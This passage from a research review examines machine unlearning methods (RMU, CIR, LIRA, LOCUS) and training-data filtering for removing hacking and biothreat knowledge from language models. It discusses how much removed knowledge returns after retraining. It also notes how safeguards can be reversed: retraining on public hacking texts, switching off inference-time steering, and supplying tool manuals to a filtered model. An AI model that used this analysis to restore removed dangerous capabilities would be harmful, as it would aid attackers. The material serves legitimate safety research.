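Zhu and colleagues varied the forget texts but always used Wikipedia articles as the retain set. One alternative set of forget texts came from CTFtime, a site about hacking contests. For others, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write lists of key facts or textbook chapters on cybersecurity. They applied RMU and two other methods, Representation Rerouting (RR) and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), to Mistral-7B, which scored 41.5% on WMDP-Cyber and 66.0% in computer security before unlearning.

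| Forget texts | RMU: WMDP-Cyber / computer security | RR: WMDP-Cyber / computer security | ELM: WMDP-Cyber / computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' GitHub passages | 24.4 / 64.3 | 26.0 / 26.0 | 26.5 / 43.0 |
| CTFtime | 27.0 / 65.3 | 26.8 / 35.7 | 32.9 / 61.3 |
| Generated fact lists | 23.0 / 65.0 | 24.9 / 51.7 | 32.0 / 42.3 |

Neither the official GitHub passages nor the generated texts consistently preserved more computer security knowledge. With RR, the generated fact lists removed slightly more hacking knowledge than the GitHub passages and left computer security accuracy almost 26 points higher. With ELM, the GitHub passages and the generated textbooks both brought WMDP-Cyber accuracy to 26.5%, but computer security accuracy ended at 43.0% with the GitHub passages and 27.0% with the textbooks.

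When Zhu and colleagues used RMU, the computer security score hardly changed whichever texts they chose, but some texts damaged other skills. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 50.2% to 4.5% after training on the CTFtime texts.

The results for RMU on Llama-3-8B suggest that the choice of forget texts is not the main cause of the drop in computer security accuracy. That accuracy ended between 25.0% and 37.0% with all five sets of text that Zhu and colleagues tried. One set was web text that GPT-4o-mini had picked out as relevant to cybersecurity. It left WMDP-Cyber accuracy almost unchanged at 46.7%, but computer security accuracy still fell to 26.3%, about what guessing would give.

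Each figure averages the three best settings from a search, so the runs differ in their settings as well as their texts. The search also gave no separate weight to computer security. A search that did might have found settings that preserved more of that knowledge.

### Why Wikipedia became the text to keep

Li and colleagues collected separate retain sets for biology and computing, but for RMU's main results they instead used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for both fields. They found that RMU worked better when the retain texts were clearly different from the forget texts, and explained that similar texts could let the model relearn what it was supposed to lose.

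RMU's two loss terms show why similar texts cause trouble. Suppose that a token has the same activation $\mathbf{a}_0$ in both sets and appears equally often in each. The forget term pulls the activation towards the random target $c\mathbf{u}$, while the retain term, with its weight $\alpha$, pulls it back towards $\mathbf{a}_0$. The total loss is lowest at

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{c\,\mathbf{u} + \alpha\,\mathbf{a}_0}{1+\alpha}.$$

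With the value of 1200 that Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B, the activation would move only 1/1201 of the way to the target. In real passages, a word's activations vary with context, so the conflict is rarely this extreme. But a guide to network sniffing for administrators would have a lot in common with one for intruders. Adding the administrators' guide to the retain set would protect it, and probably much of the intruders' guide as well.

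Using Wikipedia text avoids this conflict, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it made RMU less precise. They released the unused retain sets and encouraged other researchers to try them.

Those sets would probably not have solved the problem. Li and colleagues built the computing set from GitHub searches for data structures, databases, computer architecture, operating systems, web development and systems programming. None of these terms is about defensive security, so the set has no passages chosen to teach intrusion detection, malware analysis or secure configuration, though some web development guides may mention security. It mainly covers college computer science, where accuracy barely fell anyway.

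The biology retain set has a similar gap. Li and colleagues sampled papers from across general biology but used keywords to exclude those on the topics of the WMDP-Bio questions. Dual-use virology is one of those topics, so the filter probably removed many of the papers that would have helped the model retain ordinary virology.

Later studies have varied the texts they use. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* used the released computing texts as its reference for harmless activations. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tried several combinations and settled on equal parts WikiText and question-answer pairs generated from the subject-specific texts. Pan and Wang used general facts from Wikidata, a public database. None of these studies added text selected for its value to defenders.

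### Threat reports as text to keep

A more direct approach is to put security writing in the retain set. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*. They collected threat intelligence reports, in which security analysts describe attackers and their methods, and had GPT-4o score each one from 0 to 5 for offensive detail. They put reports that scored 5 in the forget set and those below 2 in the retain set, and discarded the rest so that the two sets would overlap less.

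The researchers tested hacking knowledge with questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. To check what the model had kept, they used MMLU and about 1,900 questions on data structures, computer organisation, networks and operating systems. Some runs combined gradient ascent or NPO with ordinary training on the retained reports. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

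| Method | Hacking | General computer science | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 62.0 | 57.2 | 62.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9 | 16.0 | 28.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retained reports | 16.8 | 30.2 | 59.8 |
| NPO | 29.8 | 33.4 | 23.0 |
| NPO with retained reports | 50.1 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| RMU | 58.7 | 56.6 | 61.1 |

With gradient ascent, adding the reports recovered 93% of the points Llama had lost on MMLU but only 34% of those it had lost in general computer science, and Llama stayed poor at hacking. With NPO, adding the reports recovered 92% of the computer science loss but also 63% of the hacking loss.

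The results for Mistral-7B were less clear. Adding the reports to gradient ascent recovered almost no general computer science knowledge. Adding them to NPO raised the computer science score from 17.5% to 39.7%, compared with 54.2% before unlearning. The hacking score ended at 27.2%, close to guessing. So the retain training could restore some computing knowledge without restoring much hacking knowledge, at least on these tests.

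RMU barely removed anything from Llama in this experiment. This would be expected if similar retain texts interfere with forgetting, but Lang and colleagues also used settings that Li and colleagues had tuned for Zephyr-7B, which could also explain the failure.

The experiment doesn't answer the main question because it didn't test defensive knowledge. A model might have kept its ability to recognise an intrusion without getting better at questions on data structures, or the reverse. Any fluent text might have restored much of the MMLU score, but Lang and colleagues didn't repeat the runs with Wikipedia articles in place of the reports, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the security content.

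### When facts share a sentence

The texts a model was trained on may also affect how easily it can forget. Material on software flaws often describes an attack and its fix together, which could link the two more closely inside the model. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this idea with facts about fictional people rather than about hacking.

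The main experiment used Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B, trained on 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as who someone's father was. Some copies of the models learned each fact from its own short text. Others learned from paragraphs that combined many facts about one person, or from paragraphs that gave each fact its own sentence. Every copy had three differently worded versions of its texts.

The researchers then tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts and keep the rest. They used gradient ascent and task vectors. The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the unwanted facts and subtracts the resulting change in its weights. As the researchers strengthened the removal, they tracked how likely the model was to complete unseen statements of the unwanted and retained facts. A score of 0.5 means the model lost both at the same rate, and a higher score means more selective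 removal.

The table averages four runs for each model, two with each removal method. The last row is for a different task, in which the researchers removed every fact about 10 of the people.

| Text the model learned from | Facts to remove | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate text for each fact | 100 random facts | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Paragraphs with one fact per sentence | 100 random facts | 0.64 | 0.59 |
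| Paragraphs that weave facts together | 100 random facts | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Paragraphs that weave facts together | All facts about 10 people | 0.57 | 0.56 |

When the facts were put in separate sentences instead of woven together, Llama regained most of the selectivity it had lost, and Gemma regained more than half. The facts were the same, so the difficulty came from how the text presented them. Removing everything about a person was also easier than removing single facts from woven paragraphs, presumably because fewer paragraphs mixed facts to forget with facts to keep.

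Removal became harder when only the facts to remove had several phrasings in the training text, and generally easier when only the retained facts did. This could make hacking knowledge harder to remove, because a large training collection probably describes common techniques like buffer overflows in many ways.

The result gives good reason to suspect that some entanglement comes from the way people write about security. It is weaker evidence of how much does, since Wu and colleagues added the facts by fine-tuning finished models and didn't test knowledge from the original training. A model may also be able to work out one fact from another even if it learned them from separate sentences. For example, someone who knows that Heartbleed worked because the code never checked a message's length can easily work out the fix.

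## Whether more selective methods spare general computing

If knowledge of attack and knowledge of defence are inseparable inside a model, any method that removes one should damage the other. If the damage instead comes from imprecise methods like RMU, a more precise method should remove as much hacking knowledge with less damage. Several newer methods try to change only what is specific to the dangerous material. Their results suggest that much of the damage to general knowledge is avoidable, but they don't establish whether the same is true for knowledge of defensive security.

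### Directions that many facts share

Sondej and Yang designed a method called Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) after studying how a model unlearns a single harmless fact. They computed the change that would make Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, less likely to name Paris as the capital of France. That change also weakened the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. It weakened facts about what substances contain, such as sodium in salt, only 7% to 10% as strongly. A model can become less likely to answer "Paris" in many ways, including by losing the link between Paris and France or by losing the meaning of "capital", which affects every other country.

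The arithmetic of training explains this spillover. A model's layers contain matrices of weights, and each matrix turns an incoming activation $\mathbf{a}$ into an output. To make a prediction less likely, training works out a gradient $\mathbf{g}$, a list of numbers that shows how changing the output would affect the training loss. It then changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\mathbf{g}\,\mathbf{a}^{\top},$$

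where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the model later reads a different text, which has the activation $\mathbf{b}$ at the same point. The output for that text shifts by

$$\Delta W\,\mathbf{b} = -\eta\,(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b})\,\mathbf{g}.$$

The dot product $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}$ is large when the two activations point in similar directions. Much of an activation carries general information, such as the grammar and subject of a sentence, so unlearning one sentence shifts similar sentences almost as much.

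CIR subtracts the general part before it computes the change. It finds the average activation across many texts, and then the principal components, which are the directions in which the activations vary most around that average. It removes whatever part of $\mathbf{a}$ lies along the average, which leaves $\mathbf{a}'$, and then the part along each of the $k$ components $\mathbf{p}_i$:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{pure}} = \mathbf{a}' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{p}_i)\,\mathbf{p}_i$$

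It treats the gradients the same way. Sondej and Yang chose 24 components for the activations and 36 for the gradients, though anything from 12 to 48 worked about as well.

In a simplified example, each activation has two numbers, the first for what all security texts share and the second for what is specific to a fact. A hacking fact has the activation $(4, 3)$ and a defensive fact has $(4, 1)$. Ordinary unlearning shifts the hacking fact in proportion to $4 \times 4 + 3 \times 3 = 25$ and the defensive fact in proportion to $4 \times 4 + 3 \times 1 = 19$, so the side effect is 76% as strong as the intended one. CIR reduces the hacking activation to $(0, 3)$ before computing the change, so the two shifts become 9 and 3, and the side effect falls to 33%. CIR can protect defensive knowledge only where its specific part differs from that of hacking knowledge. If the defensive fact also had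 the activation $(4, 3)$, it would shift exactly as much as the hacking fact under either method.

Sondej and Yang got the best results when they computed the shared directions from the forget set itself. This protects whatever most of the hacking sentences have in common, presumably including the general subject of security. RMU probably does the opposite, because a common subject or vocabulary easily triggers its distortion. This is a good reason to expect CIR to do less harm to a model's answers to defenders' questions, although Sondej and Yang did not test such questions.

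CIR also has an easier task than RMU. It removes a list of particular facts, whereas RMU has to affect answers to questions whose content it never saw. Sondej and Yang had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write short sentences stating the answer to each exam question, and they trained on three per question, so the training text covers the whole test. *SHRED* found that the standard forget set matches the hacking questions much less closely. A low score after CIR shows that the method can remove facts someone has written down, but it is little evidence about unlisted facts on the same subject. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that a real safeguard would have to cover orders of magnitude more facts. The main obstacle is that experts would have to write out the dangerous facts, and publishing such a list would itself be a security risk. Computing power is less of a problem, since removing 165 hacking facts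 took a little over three minutes on one processor.

### How large CIR's advantage is

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, with 165 hacking questions and 112 biology questions that were not used to develop the method. To limit general damage, Sondej and Yang stopped unlearning once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest to see whether the missing answers would return.

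CIR was compared with two other methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Circuit Breakers trains a model until its activations on the forget set no longer point in their original directions. Circuit Breakers was the better of the two, but after retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 30 times as large as that of Circuit Breakers in hacking and 80 times as large in biology.

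These ratios are less precise than they seem. A model's accuracy can fall by at most about 75 points, from a perfect score to guessing. CIR's reduction in biology was 80 times as large as that of Circuit Breakers, so the Circuit Breakers reduction must have been less than one point, or about one question out of 112. In hacking it must have been no more than 2.5 points, or about four questions out of 165. One more lost question could have halved the biology ratio. The ratios still show that practically nothing removed by Circuit Breakers stayed removed.

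The paper also reports that CIR disrupted general performance 30 times less, but this figure comes from the stopping rules. Sondej and Yang let the other methods raise the Wikipedia loss by 3%, compared with 0.1% for CIR. The looser limit favoured the other methods, which couldn't lower accuracy by more than one point under the stricter one.

A separate experiment gives a clearer comparison because every method had the same 0.5% limit on damage and none used training on retained text. The scores are accuracy on WMDP-Cyber after retraining, so lower is better.

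| Method | Layers 0–6 | Layers 6–12 | Layers 12–18 | Layers 18–24 | Layers 24–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers' forget loss | 55.2 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| The same forget loss with CIR | 51.0 | 43.7 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 51.4 |
| CIR with a forget loss on feed-forward blocks | 47.4 | 37.4 | 44.5 | 48.2 | 41.0 |

The feed-forward blocks in each layer seem to store most of a model's facts. In layers 6 to 12, adding CIR to the same forget loss reduced the surviving above-chance accuracy from 32.2 points to 18.7, a drop of 42%. In the other layers, the reduction was only about four to six points. Also changing the forget loss lowered the best result to 12.4 points. Each case used the same facts and damage limit, so the differences must come from the method.

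The results are less impressive in absolute terms. Under the strict 0.1% limit and without training on retained text, a model treated with CIR still answered 41% of hacking questions and 51% of biology questions correctly after retraining. Training on retained text improved these results. Some of the remaining accuracy comes from questions whose answers a model can guess from the wording.

The Wikipedia loss is a sensitive test of overall damage, but a model could lose a good deal of security knowledge related to the target without exceeding the limit. Suppose the loss starts at 2, so that the limit allows an average rise of 0.002 per token. If one Wikipedia token in a thousand depends on security knowledge, the loss on those tokens could rise by 2 before training stopped, which would cut the probability the model gives the correct token to about a seventh of its former value. In the hacking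 runs, Sondej and Yang also trained on web pages about computer science and technology to protect that knowledge, but the Wikipedia limit doesn't measure how well this worked.

The CIR evaluation also used a version of WMDP without most of the skill-based questions. CIR assumes that whatever many texts share is irrelevant to the knowledge being removed, which is reasonable for isolated facts. But reading code is a general skill that presumably relies on representations shared across many texts, and attackers need it as much as programmers do. CIR would probably leave that skill intact, which would preserve general computing ability but not hinder attackers who rely on it.

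### Making a forbidden question look ordinary

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* describes a different approach, LIRA, which trains a model to represent a hacking question as if it were an ordinary one, so that the later layers receive no dangerous request.

For unlearning, LIRA alternates between two steps. The researchers freeze the language model and train a second network, a classifier, to distinguish hacking questions from ordinary computing questions by looking at the model's activations. They then freeze the classifier and train some of the model's middle layers to lower its score on hacking questions. In Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 42 layers, they changed layers 9 to 24. The loss for this step is

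$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[c(g(m))\big] + \lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{b}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_0(b)\,\Vert\,f(b)\big)\big].$$

Here $m$ is a hacking question, $g(m)$ lists the activations it produces, and $c$ is the classifier's score for how much they look like hacking. In the other term, $b$ is an ordinary question, and $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the current model's predictions $f(b)$ have moved from the original model's predictions $f_0(b)$. The weights $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_r$ set the balance between the two terms. After each round, a new classifier is trained to detect whatever signs of hacking remain, and the model is trained to hide those too.

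RMU pushes activations on hacking text towards a random point far outside their usual range, while LIRA moves them into a region the model already uses for harmless questions. This may be why, in the same study, models often produced strings of nonsense after RMU but mostly did not after LIRA.

The researchers tested both methods, along with gradient difference, on Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured multiple-choice accuracy and the loss on written answers to hacking and ordinary computing questions.

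| Model and method | WMDP-Cyber accuracy, change in points | Loss on hacking answers | Loss on computing answers | MMLU accuracy, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma, RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma, gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Llama, LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama, RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
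| Llama, gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

Gemma's score on WMDP-Cyber fell from 58% to about 37% with LIRA and 34% with RMU. The LIRA score matches the ideal result for a model that knew the answer to every harmless question in the test. LIRA also did much more to stop the model from writing out hacking answers. It raised the loss by 5.4, which makes each correct token about 220 times less likely on average, while RMU raised it by 1.7, which makes each correct token about five and a half times less likely.

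The table shows no change in general computing knowledge for either LIRA or RMU, even though RMU removed slightly more hacking knowledge from Gemma. The measure can detect damage, because gradient difference made correct computing tokens almost seven times less likely in the same model. The table therefore gives no evidence that LIRA spares general computing knowledge better than RMU does. RMU also barely changed accuracy in college computer science in the 2024 results, so other methods have little room to improve on it in general computing.

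The two studies used very different standards for "no damage". The zeros are rounded, so the loss could have risen by up to 0.05, which would make each correct token about 5% less likely. If the loss on computing answers had started at 1, that rise would be fifty times the relative increase that CIR allows on Wikipedia text.

Neither study measured defensive security, where RMU appears to do its worst damage. The ordinary questions in the LIRA experiment came from WMDP's computing texts, on subjects such as data structures and operating systems. A classifier could separate hacking from these subjects by detecting anything about security. LIRA would then make every security question, including one about how to spot an intrusion, look like a question about ordinary programming. The researchers could test for this by adding defenders' questions to the ordinary set and keeping some aside for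 scoring.

### Equal forgetting with unequal damage

*Where, What, and How to Forget* comes closer to separating attack from defence. Its method, LOCUS, pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one that has the same topic and context but a different intent. Subtracting one question's activations from the other's should largely cancel out their shared vocabulary, leaving directions that reflect the hazardous purpose. LOCUS removes the part of those directions that does not overlap with directions the model uses for general tasks.

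The study compared LOCUS with gradient ascent applied to the whole model. In Qwen3-8B, WMDP-Cyber accuracy was 39.9% after LOCUS and 40.8% after gradient ascent, so the amount of forgetting was nearly the same. The model lost 4.2% of its original performance on general tests with LOCUS and 12.6% with gradient ascent, in figures that appear to combine the runs for all three WMDP subjects. About two-thirds of the damage from gradient ascent was therefore avoidable, which is good evidence that less selective methods cause much of the general damage.

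Removing the last part reduced general performance more. Letting LOCUS edit 1% of the weights instead of 0.1% lowered the average WMDP score from 53.7% to 41.2%, and the model still kept 96.1% of its general performance. Raising the limit to 5% lowered the WMDP score by only another 2.4 points, and the model kept 91.8% of its general performance.

Harmless questions and ordinary code reading could explain part of the remaining score of about 40%. Another part could come from entanglement. If hacking knowledge overlaps with general computing knowledge, a method that protects what they share must leave some hacking knowledge in place. With such methods, entanglement may cause incomplete forgetting instead of collateral damage.

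*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* states this limit exactly for its own method. The method permits only those changes that have almost no effect on the activations of retained text. Let $N$ be the projection onto directions that retained text hardly uses, and let $H_F$ hold the activations of the forget set. Every permitted change $E$ satisfies $E = EN$, so its effect on the forget set is

$$E H_F = E N H_F.$$

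If $N H_F = 0$, the forget set lies entirely in directions the retained text uses, and no permitted change can affect it. Real activations will rarely overlap so completely, but if the retain set included defensive security texts that shared most of their directions with hacking texts, the method could remove little of the hacking knowledge. Adding such texts and checking how much less the model forgets would measure entanglement fairly directly.

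### What comes back after retraining

High selectivity matters less if the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. The simplest example is *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, which lowers the hacking score and barely affects MMLU by steering the model without changing any weights. Anyone who controls the model can switch the steering off and restore its hacking ability. A low hacking score and an intact general score therefore don't prove that the knowledge was removed.

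When a method changes the model's weights, researchers test whether the knowledge survived by training the model further. Li and colleagues restored the WMDP-Cyber score after RMU by training on the same hacking texts they had used to remove the knowledge, so the model could have learned some of the material again.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* avoids most of this problem. Deeb and Roger divided their filtered WMDP questions into five groups of 157, chosen so that knowing the answers in one group should help little with another. They made the model unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth. If accuracy on the fifth group rises, the knowledge was probably still in the weights, because the retraining didn't supply it.

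The researchers applied RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, and kept the drop in accuracy on questions the model was meant to still answer to 5% or less. They then gave the unlearned and original models the same retraining and divided the unlearned model's score by the original's. For knowledge from the original training, this recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. They also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and most of its lost accuracy returned.

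The 88% includes points earned by guessing. If the untouched model had scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57.2%, which keeps about 80% of the original accuracy above chance. A model that had forgotten everything would still have a recovery rate of 38% from guessing alone. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge survived. But the WMDP test pooled hacking with biology, so there is no separate rate for hacking.

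Deeb and Roger also tested whether retraining could expose individual facts that a model had hidden. They taught a model randomly generated birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the rest. The layers that had learned the birthdays were unchanged by the unlearning, so the knowledge must have remained. Retraining the model on some of the unlearned birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The unlearning had suppressed some facts and mostly spared very similar ones, but it had not removed any.

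### Whether damage makes unlearning reversible

Sondej and Yang propose that collateral damage and reversibility have the same cause. In their account, a blunt method makes a hacking answer less likely mainly by breaking general concepts that many texts share. Retraining the model on related material repairs those concepts, which also occur in the new texts, and this brings back the hacking answer. If a method breaks only what is specific to one fact, training on other facts doesn't repair it.

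The evidence comes from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. The researchers recorded each run's WMDP score when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, then let the unlearning continue. Retraining raised the final scores, but at most back to the level at the 0.1% point, so it reversed most of the forgetting that came after that point but not the forgetting before it. In a further test on hacking facts, the researchers let CIR do up to 1% damage, and the score after retraining hardly improved.

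One of the Circuit Breakers runs also fits the idea. The model's accuracy on hacking facts fell and then abruptly rose during unlearning, because training on the retain set undid the earlier change. This may be the same problem that led Li and colleagues to choose Wikipedia articles as RMU's retain set.

The 0.1% threshold is less certain than the pattern. Sondej and Yang found it by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held in these runs. It might differ for another model or measure of damage.

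They cite Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates as support, on the grounds that those experiments allowed a 5% disruption of the retain loss. Deeb and Roger actually limited the drop in accuracy on retained questions, not the change in retain loss. Their results still partly fit the thesis. When they applied RMU to a set of historical dates so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material, so more damage did not lead to more removal. But none of their experiments kept damage close to zero, so they couldn't show that careful unlearning lasts.

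Deeb and Roger also tested removal on a model that had learned random birthdays through fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high after RMU but was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so these last two methods removed most of the facts for good, even though all three had the same 5% limit on lost accuracy. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than the original training does. Whether removal lasts therefore seems to depend on how the model learned a fact, as well as on how much damage the removal did.

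Low damage to general text doesn't by itself guarantee that the removal is permanent. A steering rule that acted only on hacking questions would do no damage to Wikipedia text, but it would still be completely reversible. At most, low damage may guarantee permanence for methods that change the weights the way CIR does.

A 2026 experiment with six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggests that models recover in more than one way, though it covered only biology. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. The experimenter retrained each unlearned version on school-level maths problems, which contain hardly any biology.

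The version unlearned with gradient difference behaved as Sondej and Yang would predict. It started at about guessing level on both WMDP-Bio and MMLU. Retraining raised its WMDP-Bio score from 26.4% to 54.1% and its MMLU score from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the biology score probably rose because the model had regained a general ability to answer questions.

The RMU version recovered even more biology, rising from 28.1% to 69.5%, or 92% of the lost points, but its MMLU score fell from 62.5% to 59.2%. General repair can't easily explain that combination, and maths problems seem unlikely to rebuild broken biological concepts. More plausibly, RMU had left the knowledge largely intact but distorted the model's activations, and retraining weakened that distortion. In the same experiment, cancelling the average distortion in the RMU version's activations, with no retraining, also raised its WMDP-Bio score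 from 28.0% to 53.9%. A third version, made with a method called IDK-AP, had an MMLU score of only 47.3%, which suggests considerable general damage, yet it regained only 14% of its lost biology points. Maths training may have been the wrong kind of repair for it.

A model's exam score can rise without usable knowledge returning. The same experiment examined written answers from two models, one made with RMU and one with a variant of it, after cancelling the distortion in their activations. Among the answers that changed, the reasoning supported the correct choice in only 40% for RMU and 47% for the variant. In most of the others, the reasoning contradicted the choice or made no sense. A smaller check after the maths training found a similar pattern.

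For questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, their reasoning supported the choice only 63% and 60% of the time, so some of the incoherence came from the unlearned models and had nothing to do with the recovery. The percentages could also have come from groups of only about 30 answers. This evidence is too weak to conclude that more than half of the recovery was false. Exam scores seem to overstate how much knowledge comes back, but probably not by enough to support the claim that RMU removes it.

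These results support a modest form of Sondej and Yang's thesis. Broad damage is a poor way to remove knowledge, and some of what it seems to remove will return when the model trains on something else. But selective removal has a drawback in security, because attackers and defenders need to understand some of the same concepts, such as missing length checks like the one behind Heartbleed. If many security texts use that concept, CIR will treat it as shared and preserve it for attackers as well as defenders. A blunter method could damage the concept, but ordinary training on security texts would probably restore it.

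## What the results mean for filtering training data and for defenders' access

A developer can also keep hacking knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, which means leaving hacking texts out of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main collection of text. The unlearning results are a poor guide to how much filtering would damage a model, because the two methods do damage in different ways.

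### What unlearning can predict

Unlearning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Some of the large drop in computer security accuracy probably occurred because RMU distorts how the model processes text that resembles the forget set. Filtering the training data avoids this kind of damage because the model never learns the filtered material.

Filtering has a different drawback. A filter usually accepts or rejects whole documents, so rejecting a page because it contains an exploit also removes any fix described there. How much this matters depends on what the remaining documents cover. Textbooks and programming courses repeatedly explain buffer overflows, so a model could be trained without thousands of attack tutorials and still learn to check input lengths. A flaw in an obscure product may have only one write-up, so rejecting that document would remove the only description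 of the fix.

Separating harmful texts from harmless ones is a problem for filtering, as it is for unlearning. Some harmless material got into the hacking forget set, and a filter based on the same selection would drop it, with no retain set to make up for the mistake. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, which could in principle remove an exploit from a page and keep the repair instructions.

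### Filtering experiments so far

The most thorough public test of filtering is in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some without texts related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models knew much less of the material in WMDP-Bio, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

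But the experiment didn't test the subject that unlearning damaged most. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology questions to check that knowledge of harmless biology had survived, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. Their results therefore can't show whether filtering preserves knowledge of closely related subjects, even in biology.

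Their filter also caught a lot of harmless text. In the last stage of training, the keyword list alone rejected 9.36% of documents. A trained classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them, which lowered the share to 4.96%. A keyword list for hacking would probably flag even more harmless text, because defenders regularly write about exploits, payloads and malware.

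In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Scores on prose, code, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. This is encouraging, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose. The stable code score is little evidence about the effects of filtering hacking texts, because the filter didn't target them.

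Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in a test and still fail in use. The classifier that did best on artificial documents was a large model prompted with a description of the forbidden content. When they added it to the filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

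*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did filter cybersecurity texts. The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and code, with or without collections of specialised text. The cybersecurity collection consisted of about 40 million tokens of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. The researchers measured how well each model predicted new text and converted the result into a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.85 means that a model predicts a kind of text as well as the unfiltered model did after 85% of its training.

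The filtered models had an average ratio of 0.99 on general text, so filtering barely reduced their performance there. But the cybersecurity collection mixes attack and defence. If a model became worse at predicting both papers on exploits and papers on intrusion detection, both losses would count as successful removal.

| Study | Text left out | Test of removed knowledge | Closest test of useful knowledge |
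|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to biological threats | WMDP-Bio questions | High-school and college biology |
| Chen and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | WMDP questions | Chemistry and biology questions |
| Roland and colleagues | Papers on security, networking and operating systems, plus three other fields | Predicting similar texts | Predicting general text and code |

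No published experiment appears to have filtered hacking texts and then measured attack and defence skills separately. AI companies may have run one privately. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies reveal very little about it, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright. OpenAI has said that it filtered harmful content from the training data for a model with downloadable weights, but it singled out biosecurity, not hacking.

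### What a filtered model could still do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and supplied a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well on these questions. An attacker could similarly give a filtered model the manual for a hacking tool, and such manuals are often public.

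Hacking knowledge may also be easier to restore by retraining than biothreat knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to restoring biothreat knowledge could be finding good texts, since experts may have to collect them. Li and colleagues found their hacking texts by searching GitHub, so an attacker could easily assemble a similar collection.

Filtering may also leave a model able to find flaws in code, which is the harder part of hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, which would explain why it works less well against toxic language. The commands of a particular attack tool are knowledge of this kind, but the ability to read unfamiliar code isn't, because a model learns it from ordinary programs that no developer would want to leave out. A filtered model might therefore be unable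 to set up the tool but still able to spot the flaw that an attacker needs. That would be good for programmers who want their code reviewed, but it would limit how much protection filtering can give.

Errors in the filter would make filtering even less effective. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their training data and treated that half as general text, so the filter missed about half of the specialised material. The filtered model's average compute ratio on the specialised subjects was then 0.85. Hacking advice is scattered across forums, code comments and bug reports, so a real filter could easily miss a large share.

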